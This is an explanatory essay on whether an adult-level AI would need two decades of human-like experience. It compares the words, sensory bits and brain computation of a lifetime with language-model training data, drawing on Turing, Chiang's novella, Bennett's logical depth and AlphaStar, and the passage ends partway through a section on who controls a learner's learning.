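# How Much Human Experience an Adult-Level AI Would Need, and Whether That Experience Can Be Modelled

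## The question and its terms

A human being takes about two decades to become a competent adult. In that time a child learns to walk, speak and read, gets to know particular people, goes to school, and lives with the consequences of many mistakes. Developers train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, by adjusting it until it can predict how text continues. This takes weeks or months and an enormous body of text, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts. The largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, went through 15.1 trillion tokens in the first stage of its training. A token is the unit of text such a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than a word. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night,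 would need more than 80,000 years to read that much, and a child hears or reads only a minute fraction of it while growing up.

The contrast raises two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a machine with the general competence of an adult would need anything equivalent to those twenty years, in amount or in kind. The second is whether a computer can model human experience at all. Answering one does not settle the other. Even if competence did require twenty years of life among other people, an engineer who could simulate such a life would still have a way to build the machine. And if no computer could ever reproduce what it is like to grow up, a machine might still become competent, as long as competence didn't depend on that part of growing up. Only someone who thinks both that a certain kind of experience is necessary and that a computer can neither have it nor reproduce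 it must conclude that such a machine is impossible.

### What counts as adult level

Adult-level AI is a system that matches the range and skill of an ordinary educated adult across mental tasks, whatever its inner workings. This definition judges a system by its performance, as Turing (1950) did in *Computing machinery and intelligence*. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to work out who is who. A machine takes one player's part and is judged by how often the interrogator guesses wrong, regardless of how it produces its answers.

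*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, provides the closest modern standard. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult, and it measures those skills using methods from the psychology of intelligence testing. The test covers ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory and vision. It excludes motor skills, touch and economic value. The required level is that of one educated person, well below the pooled knowledge of all educated people.

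On this scheme GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Developers have released much stronger systems since, so the totals are out of date, and the scores for individual abilities are more informative. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. The standard measures performance, but it rightly includes this item on learning. An adult who starts a new job remembers on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday, and a system that cannot do this falls short of adult level however much it knew on its first day.

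Critics have raised different objections to the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates it highly for naming its reference group precisely, but notes that it does not settle whether performing tasks on request is enough. This matters because adults mostly have to notice for themselves what needs doing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard altogether, arguing that human cognition is not really general, and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That is a fair objection to the word "general", but it has less force against "adult-level", which implies only a match with people. The two measures should also be kept separate here because defining competence as speed of learning already partly answers the question of how much experience competence needs.

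### Lived and recorded experience

Lived experience is what a learner itself perceives and does over time, in a world that responds to its actions. Recorded experience is the text, images, video and other traces of other people's lives that a machine can learn from. A cook who oversalts a soup, tastes it, watches her family leave it, and uses less salt the next day is learning from lived experience. A program that processes every published soup recipe and the complaints readers posted underneath has only recorded experience, though far more of it than any one cook.

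Lived experience includes both watching and doing. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, distinguish between learning from observation and learning from action, and children do both. Between six and twelve months, infants get better at telling apart the speech sounds of their native language and worse at telling apart foreign ones, largely by listening. They learn to walk by trying, and watching others walk helps them little. Observation alone makes it hard to tell a cause from a correlation, while learning by action often takes a very large number of attempts.

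That last weakness concerns sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A cook who gets the salt right after three pots of soup is more sample-efficient than one who needs thirty. But the comparison depends on which experience is counted. The quick cook may have eaten a thousand soups before she made one, and she was born with a tongue that registers salt. A prior is what a learner assumes about the world before it sees the data in question. A strong prior can make a learner look efficient when much of the learning happened earlier or elsewhere. Measured only by number of words, people are far more sample-efficient than language models. Much of the disagreement is about how much of this gap comes from priors, from the other senses or from a better way of learning.

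### Three senses of modelling

The claim that a computer can model human experience may mean that it can predict what a person does, do the same job by any means, or have the same inner states. In the case of the cook who tastes her soup every evening and adds salt, the computer would predict that she will add salt, salt the soup by any method that works, or have the inner states she has when she tastes it.

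A program with a year of records from a cook's kitchen might predict how much salt she adds to her soup to within a pinch. It could do this using patterns that have little to do with flavour, such as her adding more salt on Sundays, when her brother comes to dinner. The same program may be unable to work out how much salt to add to an unfamiliar soup in a different household.

A device could replace the program by measuring the salt in the broth and adding more until it reaches the level the family likes. The soup would be as good as hers, so the device would do this part of her job. But it would be useless for predicting what she does. When a cold dulls her sense of taste, she will add far too much salt, and nothing in the device corresponds to that.

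Neither achievement shows whether a machine tastes anything. To share her inner states, it would need to sense saltiness, and perhaps also feel the small annoyance at a flat soup. Conversely, a being that tasted exactly what she tastes might be a clumsy cook with unpredictable habits. Turing made part of this point when he remarked that a machine's teacher may be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent while largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. He also defined reward and punishment for a machine purely by their effect on its later behaviour, and pointed out that such definitions presuppose no feelings.

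The definition of adult-level AI requires modelling only in the sense of doing the same job. Modelling in the other two senses could still prove necessary in practice. Much adult work consists of anticipating other people, and Hendrycks and colleagues list the ability to attribute mental states to others among the requirements for an AGI. Whether the job also requires feeling anything depends on how competence works, which no definition can settle.

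### How current systems learn

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Before training, the weights are random. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, consists of predicting text. Given the words "the soup needs more", the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the text goes on with "salt", the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "salt": about 0.69 for a probability of one half, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Over a text of T tokens, training reduces the average,

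loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually stands in place t. An algorithm works out which way to nudge each weight so as to lower the loss, nudges all of them slightly, and moves on to the next batch. The flagship of *K2-Horizon* took 450,000 such steps, with some 34 million tokens to each. No one tells the model anything about soup. It absorbs facts about soup because they help with the prediction.

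Nearly all of this is recorded experience, though some of it is recorded indirectly, because the K2 Team's software generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining material as worked solutions, dialogues and rewritten text. The flagship model was then trained on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully selected documents, in a stage the team calls mid-training.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and those that score well on a reward become more likely. The reward may come from people's judgements of the model's answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. In the K2 Team's version, copies of the model each practised one kind of work, such as searching for information or using software tools. Each copy acted in a closed-off computer environment, with a search engine or with a simulated user. A checking program scored the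 outcome, and training adjusted the weights to favour what had succeeded. This took 4.7 days, with several copies practising at once. The team then merged the copies and, as a last step, trained the result to imitate good examples. By the definition above, reinforcement learning includes some lived experience, though of a limited kind, since the model acts and an environment responds.

A trained model can still learn in use through in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this in 2020. For example, an assistant told that a family dislikes salt will take that into account in its next recipe. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes in-context learning from systems that write notes to an external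 store and read them back in later sessions, and from systems whose weights change with experience. Only the last of these lastingly changes the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers in Transformer, compares a model with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin.

Notes help, but they are a poor substitute where skills have to build up. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts at 97 tasks with no memory, 10.3 per cent with stored experience and 17.0 per cent with stored instruction. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) put a small model through tool use, financial questions and biology in turn. A method that only rewrote the model's prompt gained almost 40 per cent on finance, but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. One method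 that changed the weights, while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour, finished at or above its starting level on all three.

Most models nonetheless stop acquiring lasting knowledge once they are released, learning "essentially *nothing*" after deployment, as Dupoux and colleagues put it. In December 2026, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) still described businesses having to guide their models repeatedly, as if they were new employees. Developers have reasons for freezing the weights. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, because the same weights serve many purposes. If a model changed with every conversation, some users would also try to corrupt it. Further learning also puts earlier tests out of date. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) names the loss of certification as the main drawback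 of learning after release, ahead of computing time, since every safety review and sign-off applies to one particular set of weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) adds that safety training is stored in the same weights as a model's skills, so a model that can forget those skills could also forget its safety training.

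The freeze has exceptions. Providers commonly release retrained versions every few weeks or months. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant, turns users' reactions to suggested edits into rewards for its model Composer and can release updated weights as often as every five hours, after a round of tests. In November 2026, researchers at six American universities had a model rewrite some of its own weights, which raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But each session started from the original weights, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reported, so the gains did not accumulate. They would have to accumulate for this to be continual learning, in which a model keeps learning lastingly from new experience after training has ended. Mark Girolami, a Cambridge professor and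 co-founder of the company in Tech.eu's article, attributes the absence of continual learning mainly to how developers design and deploy their systems, and does not think it has to be a fundamental limit.

### Four views

Three of the four main views are about what competence requires. The first is that the years must be lived, so a machine would have to learn by acting over time in a world that responds to it, perhaps with teachers, as Turing imagined when he proposed educating a machine like a child. The second is that enough recorded experience and computing power can replace a childhood. The third is that evolution did most of the learning and the twenty years only complete it. The fourth view is about modelling, and its supporters say that no computer can model human experience, whatever data it has and however fast it runs.

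## How much experience an adult has had, in words, bits and computation

Three of the four views disagree about how much of an adult's twenty years of experience a machine would need, and the amount of experience in those years depends heavily on what one counts. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has 57,600 waking seconds a day, and about 420 million (4.2 × 10⁸) by the age of twenty. This is a slight overestimate because small children sleep more, but the other errors in these calculations are much larger. A person takes in far fewer words in that time than a language model's training data contains, but the signals from their eyes probably carry more information than that data.

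### Words

The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that the people around a child say at most about a million words a month. That comes to 60 million words by the age of five and more than 200 million by twenty. Reading two or three books a week adds about ten million words a year, which brings a twenty-year-old's total to perhaps 400 million. Children who hear little speech may get only 100,000 words a month, and one of them who never reads reaches about 30 million by twenty. Frank points out that even a child who has heard far less language than others can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

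*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, starts from 2,000 words heard or seen per hour and reaches a total of about 200 million by adulthood. That total and about 100 million words by age 13 are reasonable middle estimates.

Developers have trained recent open models on between 15 and 40 trillion tokens. The K2 Team used 15.1 trillion for its flagship, Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen 3, and Meta used about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. A token is about three quarters of a word, so an adult's 200 million words make about 270 million tokens. The models' training data is therefore between 56,000 and 150,000 times as large. With Frank's extremes in place of the middle estimate, the ratio runs from about 28,000, for a keen reader and the smallest corpus, to about a million, for a person who has heard little speech and the largest corpus.

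Frank's own comparison, with models from 2020 and 2022, gave a gap of between a thousand and a hundred thousand times. The gap has since widened because developers have collected and generated more text.

Reading more would not close the gap between the number of words a person takes in and the number a language model is trained on. The most extreme reader mentioned in *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) is the British prime minister William Gladstone, who claimed to have read 22,000 books. At 100,000 words each, that is 2.2 billion words, about one five-thousandth of what the K2 flagship processed in pretraining.

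The token count overstates how much information about the world a model receives, since software generated roughly two thirds of the K2 pretraining material. The word count understates what a child receives by even more, because it omits everything the child sees and feels, such as a father pulling the child's hand away from the stove as he says "hot".

### What the senses deliver

Yann LeCun, the computer scientist who for years led AI research at Meta, has estimated how much visual data a child receives in its first four years. He assumed that the child is awake for 16,000 hours and that its optic nerves have two million fibres, each carrying ten bytes a second. That gives about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. He compared this with a text corpus of ten trillion tokens, which at two bytes each takes up 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child's visual data is more than fifty times larger.

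The weak figure in this calculation is the ten bytes a second that LeCun allowed for each optic nerve fibre. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews the measurements behind a much lower figure. The fibres belong to ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina. Recordings from seven types of these cells in guinea pigs gave a total of about 875,000 bits a second for the animal's retina. Scaling that up to the million or so ganglion cells of a human retina gives roughly ten million bits a second, or about ten bits per fibre, compared with LeCun's eighty. LeCun also counted both eyes in full, although they mostly see the same scene.

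At ten million bits a second for the two eyes together, the four-year-old's total falls to 5.8 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 72 terabytes. Text corpora have also grown, and the largest of these, with 40 trillion tokens at two bytes each, takes up 80 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in about as much data through the eyes as that corpus holds, compared with fifty times as much in LeCun's comparison.

By age twenty, a person's eyes have delivered 4.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 525 terabytes. This is six to seven times the size of the 40-trillion-token corpus and more than seventeen times the size of a 15-trillion-token one. At LeCun's original rate, the total would have been about a hundred times the size of the larger corpus.

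A token takes up two bytes, or 16 bits, on a disk, but it contains much less information than that. English text is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1.0 to 1.5 bits, according to *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*, so a four-letter token carries about five. By this measure, the 40 trillion tokens contain some 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the twenty-year-old has taken in twenty times as many. But this comparison favours the twenty-year-old, because it removes the predictable part of the writing and leaves most of the predictable part of the seeing. The retina compresses its signal, but it still sends the brain an image of the same bedroom wall every morning. Nobody knows how small a lifetime of vision would become under equally strong compression, and the factor of twenty could easily disappear.

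The other senses together add only about an eighth to the figure for vision, according to a 1980s table by the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann that Xie and Alanwar reproduce. The table lists touch at a million bits a second, hearing and smell at 100,000 each, and taste at 1,000. Xie and Alanwar consider all such estimates accurate to within about a factor of ten, and Zimmermann's is still the only one for touch as a whole. The figure for hearing depends heavily on where one measures. A CD-quality recording for one ear runs at 705,600 bits a second, while work in the 1950s put the ear's capacity at about 8,000.

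The same problem explains why the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister get a much larger number for total sensory input, about a billion bits a second, which is a hundred times the output of the retina. Their count begins at the receptors, before the retina discards most of the signal. Over twenty years, that rate would come to 4.2 × 10¹⁷ bits, most of which never reach the brain.

Counted in tokens, a large language model has had more data than a person. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that everything a person senses between birth and adulthood comes to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A hundred billion would be about 240 tokens for every waking second, and a model trained on 15 trillion would have had 150 times as much. This result differs from the retinal figure because it depends on how images are turned into tokens. A token of text has a fairly settled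 size, but a program can divide a second of video into ten tokens or ten thousand, and it discards more detail when it uses fewer. The essay's estimate is reasonable for a program that keeps only the gist of a scene. Counting tokens can't show whether a child learns from the gist or from the detail, and the minds of blind and deaf people raise the question of how much of either a child needs.

### What gets through

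Zheng and Meister are better known for finding that people's behaviour conveys only about ten bits a second across typing, movement, perception and memory tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces, uses typing to explain this measure. The rate is the number of characters a person types per second multiplied by the information in each character. A very fast typist who enters ten letters a second, at about one bit per letter, produces ten bits a second. Hitting a key harder or blinking between two keystrokes does not change the rate, because the text is the same.

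Over the waking hours of twenty years, this rate adds up to 4.2 × 10⁹ bits, or 525 megabytes, which is a millionth of what the eyes have sent to the brain in that time. Rates for language are of a similar order of magnitude. Speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second, because those who talk faster put less information into each syllable. Readers take in between 28 and 45 bits a second.

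The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the ten-bit limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They argue that this control uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information a person handles. Xie and Alanwar accept the figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice. This matters when counting childhood experience, because a toddler spends much of the day learning to control its limbs, and a measure based on typing would miss nearly all of that learning.

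People retain even less. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information an adult holds in long-term memory, partly from the rates at which people take in and forget material, and partly from the demands of tasks that rely on memory. His estimates were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, which is between two and three bits for each waking second of twenty years. He was estimating what memory holds rather than the brain's storage capacity, which *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts at 10¹¹ to 10¹² bits, a hundred to a thousand times higher.

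The table compares these totals with a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, which is 2 × 10¹⁴ bits of information assuming about five bits per token. The row for words uses the same rate.

| What one counts | Bits by age twenty | Compared with the text corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Signals at the sense receptors | 4 × 10¹⁷ | about 2,000 times more |
| Output of the retinas | 4 × 10¹⁵ | about 20 times more |
| Choices expressed in behaviour | 4 × 10⁹ | about 50,000 times less |
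| Words heard and read | 1.4 × 10⁹ | about 150,000 times less |
| Contents of long-term memory | 10⁹ | about 200,000 times less |

The largest total is about 400 million times the smallest, so people can find a number to support almost any claim about whether people or models get more data. The output of the retinas is the most suitable total to compare with training data because, like a token count, it measures what reaches the learner. The signal is very repetitive, so this total is best treated as an upper limit on what vision could have taught. The word count is equally suitable for questions about language alone.

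Ten bits a second is the rate of a person's behavioural output, so its counterpart is the text a model writes. This rate doesn't show that people learn from little data, because a brain can adjust to millions of signals that never affect which key a finger presses. Landauer's figure measures what a person remembers, which is comparable to the knowledge a model keeps in its weights after training. A person who remembers a gigabit after seeing a few million gigabits has discarded nearly all of it, but the discarded part may still have shaped how that person sees.

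### Computation

The last measure of twenty years of experience is the amount of computation the brain does in that time. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and a common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. The brain also works during sleep, so the total includes sleeping hours. Twenty years is 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, which gives 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, which gives about 10²⁴ FLOP.

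The estimate of 10¹⁵ is uncertain. Neurons do not add and multiply numbers, so any figure is a judgement about how much arithmetic would do the same job. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* recounts that in 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle used the density of neurons and their firing rates to estimate between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ logical operations a second. *Living Together* (2017), a paper comparing human and machine intelligence, gives 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, with a question mark. Treating the two units as equal puts the brain's total by age twenty between 6 × 10²⁰ and 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

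The 32-year period comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who circulated a draft report in 2020 on when AI might become transformative, meaning that its effect on the world would match that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using the brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible. One of her estimates was the amount of computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Another, based on the whole of evolution, was far higher.

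According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, the lifetime approach first yields about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the product of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a billion seconds. Cotra thought even that was too low, for two reasons. Machines are generally less efficient than their counterparts in nature, so the first artificial mind would probably need much more computation than a brain. And if so little computation were enough, there was a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, would already have produced transformative AI. It had not, and an efficient market was unlikely to have missed such a cheap opportunity. She settled on a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP and gave the lifetime approach a weight of only 5 per cent in her forecast.

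At the time, both numbers were far above the computation used to train language models. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train, less than a sixth of the plain twenty-year sum. Two years later, Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, four times that sum. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives more recent figures. As reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), they show that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that some had taken considerably less and that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation the company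 uses.

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run of just under 10²⁶ FLOP involves about 160 times as much arithmetic as a brain performs in twenty years, and about 100 times as much as it performs in thirty-two. If the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, the same run involves about a sixth of the brain's twenty-year total.

Cotra's 10²⁸ FLOP is still a hundred times larger than such a run, but it is based on the algorithms of 2020. She expected better algorithms to reduce the computation needed for a given result by assuming that efficiency would grow by 30 per cent a year. It grew by about 200 per cent a year, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies this difference as the main error in her forecast. At 200 per cent, efficiency triples each year, so six years would reduce 10²⁸ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is within reach of the 2026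 models. At 30 per cent, the requirement would still be 2 × 10²⁷. The lower figure is an uncertain extrapolation, since Cotra warned that gains on narrow, well-defined tests might not carry over to a system that nobody had yet built.

If 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is roughly right, too little computation in training can no longer explain what current models lack compared with an adult, though in 2020 it still could have. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each generation of GPT models up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times the computation of the one before, and GPT-4 used around 10²⁵ FLOP. That is sixteen times the twenty-year sum, yet GPT-4 still fell far short of adult level on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

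Its successor GPT-5 scored about twice as high, with less pretraining computation than the intermediate model GPT-4.5. In Kaplan's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The Radar Digital report attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. Evidently, capabilities depend a great deal on how a developer uses the computation, which a total in FLOP doesn't show.

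A count of operations also leaves out what the computation worked on, so two learners could perform the same number of operations and have almost no experience in common. A brain uses part of its computation for breathing and balance and the rest for one life as it happens, while a training run processes trillions of tokens that mostly come from other people's lives or from software.

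## The view that the years must be lived

Turing began his plan for a thinking machine by estimating how long it would take to write an adult mind by hand. He thought a program good enough for his imitation game would need about 10⁹ binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, even if they discarded nothing, so he wanted a quicker method.

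Turing's alternative was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. An adult mind, he said, comes from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's mind was like a new notebook, with so little mechanism and so many blank sheets that something similar would be easy to program. Experimenters would teach one child program, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. As a first approximation, he assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

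The assumption seems odd given Turing's remark in the same paper that the electronic counterparts of nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves. At that rate, a machine would get through twenty years in a little over a week. But Turing's machine had a human teacher, who could not talk a thousand times faster.

Turing also saw that a teacher could not rely on reward and punishment alone, because a yes-or-no signal gives the pupil at most one bit each time. If each letter carries one to one and a half bits, a child who had to discover the text of the forty-line poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would need a thousand or more answers. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to give instructions in a language as well. He thought the machine could do without legs and perhaps without eyes, since the education of Helen Keller, who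 was deaf and blind, had shown that teacher and pupil need only a way to communicate in both directions.

### Chiang's twenty years

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) gives the most forceful statement of the view. In it, a company sells "digients", digital creatures that start out knowing almost nothing and learn from their owners. Ana, a former zookeeper, spends years raising one called Jax. Later she tries to interest a maker of household robots in the digients. The firm turns her down because it wants products, and years of attention have encouraged the digients to think of themselves as persons. Ana concludes that nobody can supply what the firm wants, because the abilities it is looking for come only from such an upbringing. She believes that the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create, because "experience is algorithmically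 incompressible".

Chiang's story is not evidence, but its position is more qualified than its slogan. The company runs newborn digients in a "hothouse", where they do several months of learning to see and move in about a week, and switches them to real time once they are ready for language and social contact. Ana tells the robot firm that a large enough population of digients could one day raise each other at high speed, though she privately doubts that this would produce the geniuses the firm wants. In the story, contact with people is the part that takes years. Chiang also concedes that anyone could copy a fully raised digient without limit, and he makes the moral point that each copy would have a lifetime behind it and would deserve some respect.

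### Incompressibility and depth

"Algorithmically incompressible" has an exact meaning. Take a string of bits x and a standard computer U that can run any program. The complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

A string is incompressible if no program shorter than the string prints it. A million zeros are highly compressible, since a one-line program prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly are not, because there are so few short programs compared with strings that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

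In this sense, twenty years of experience are very compressible, because so much of what the senses deliver is repetition. If a life were incompressible, as television static is, nobody could learn anything from it, because past events would be no guide to what came next.

Ana's complaint is about time, so the physicist Charles Bennett's concept of logical depth fits it better. Bennett explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) that an object is d-deep, with s bits of significance, if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. Any account on which the object arose quickly therefore contains at least s bits of arbitrary assumptions. Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) describe logical depth more simply as the minimum time a nearly incompressible program needs to compute the string.

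Suppose a simple rule changes the colours in a row of cells, and someone applies it a billion times. A short program can reproduce the final pattern by storing the rule and the first row and running every step. Another program could list the final colours and finish almost at once, but it would be far longer. If no short program is also fast, the pattern is deep. A row of identical cells is shallow, and so is a row of coin tosses, because its shortest program simply lists the results.

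Bennett's slow-growth law states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett (1994) gives the example of a flask of sterile broth, observing that the laws of thermodynamics would allow the broth to turn into bacteria by itself, and that only something like the slow-growth law explains why this takes geological time. The law is the closest mathematical equivalent of Ana's conviction, because it implies that if an adult mind is deep, no quick process is likely to make one from nothing.

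But depth is measured in steps, which have no fixed length in seconds, so the law sets a minimum amount of computation without setting a minimum number of years. If a mind has a depth of d steps, a machine that performs r steps a second needs at least d/r seconds to produce it, and a machine a thousand times faster cuts this minimum to a thousandth. Adding processors helps less than using faster ones, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

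No one knows whether an adult mind is as deep as twenty years of brain activity. History adds to an object's depth only if it leaves traces in the finished object. Bennett contrasts the solid earth with the sun, whose turbulence soon wipes out nearly all evidence of where its past sunspots were. People forget most of what happens to them, and some of it may leave no trace at all. The question is hard to settle by proof, because proving that an object is deep can take exponential effort and proving that one is shallow is impossible.

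Copying hardly changes depth, as Bennett's flask also illustrates. A single bacterium added to the broth will soon fill the flask with bacteria, because nearly all the depth was in the first one. Similarly, a developer who had spent twenty years raising one machine could have a million copies the next day, or about ten minutes of upbringing per machine.

The bacterium illustrates another gap in Ana's argument. The slow-growth law limits what a fast process can make from shallow material, but a learner need not start with shallow material. The world's books and recordings draw on billions of lives. The blogger Jukic applies this point to language models, which inherit depth from the text they are trained on. A newborn child starts with a genome that carries traces of a very long evolution. Bennett calls y deep relative to x if every near-shortest program for computing y from x runs slowly.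 Defending the twenty years with his theory would require showing that an adult mind is deep relative to everything people have written down and filmed. Nobody has shown this, and the slow-growth law does not imply it.

### Thirteen thousand years in 44 days

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program whose training run Cotra used as a yardstick, is an example of experience gained at high speed. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes it as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that the developers capped its actions per minute and that its peak rates were well below those of human players, so it did not win by acting faster.

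It began by imitating 971,000 games between people, which at ten minutes a game is about 18 years of play. Then it played against versions of itself. Twelve learning programs ran for 44 days, each processing about 50,000 steps of play a second. They used each step twice, so about 25,000 a second were new. A step covered 0.369 seconds of game time on average, which gives

12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds,

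or about 13,300 years. The total is an estimate from the developers' figures, but it agrees reasonably well with what DeepMind reported for an earlier version. Each agent in that version went through up to 200 years of play in 14 days, bit-tech reported. This is about 5,200 times faster than real time, and the later figures come to about 9,200 times for each of the twelve learners.

AlphaStar disproves the idea that a machine must take as many years to learn as its experience contains, but it doesn't show that a machine can manage with less experience. A talented person can become competitive at StarCraft II in well under a year, so the program needed more than ten thousand times as much play. Its experience was also easy to speed up, because the game is a program and DeepMind could run as many copies as it had computers for. The 13,300 years amount to about 700 million ten-minute games,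 so every mistake had its full consequences within minutes.

### The case for experience today

David Silver, one of AlphaStar's developers, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, have since made the best-known argument for learning from experience. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human data is running out as a source of progress and that AI systems should increasingly learn from the results of their own actions. One of its examples is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a system that checks proofs.

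Silver and Sutton want an agent to live in one long stream of experience, so that it keeps what it learns from one month to the next and can pursue goals that take years. They also want its rewards to come from results. If an expert approves cake recipes just by reading them, a program that learns from that approval can't discover recipes the expert underrates. If someone eats the cake and reports whether it was good, that report is what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward. The agent would also observe the world and build a model that predicts the effects of its actions. It would learn from every observation, and rewards would be only a small part of what it receives, so Turing's difficulty with "Casabianca" doesn't defeat this scheme.

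People who hold this view argue mainly from history that records are not enough. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have reasoned in terms of Newton's physics. People got past each stage by experimenting, and a machine that only studied the writings of its day would have remained at that stage.

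This is a good argument about discovery but a much weaker one about ordinary competence. An educated adult of 300 years ago also reasoned in the terms of the day and was still fully an adult. Silver and Sutton themselves write that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human capabilities "to a competent level". They think experience is necessary for going beyond human ability. Their point about the long stream does bear on adult level, because adults carry what they learn from one week to the next, and GPT-5 scored zero on that ability in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

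*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the investors Huang and Lin, describes a more radical plan at Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company wants to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, from basic movement upwards, with no pretraining. If it succeeds, it will show that lived experience can be sufficient for general competence, but not that it is necessary, since another developer might reach the same level by training on a library of text.

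### Choosing what to learn

Dupoux and colleagues argue that the difference between children and machines is who controls the learning. A toddler with a new toy may bang it, watch another child use it, listen to an adult's instructions or sit and think about it, and decides when to switch from one to another. Engineers make all such decisions for a language model in advance. They select the data, set the order of the training stages and judge when each is finished.

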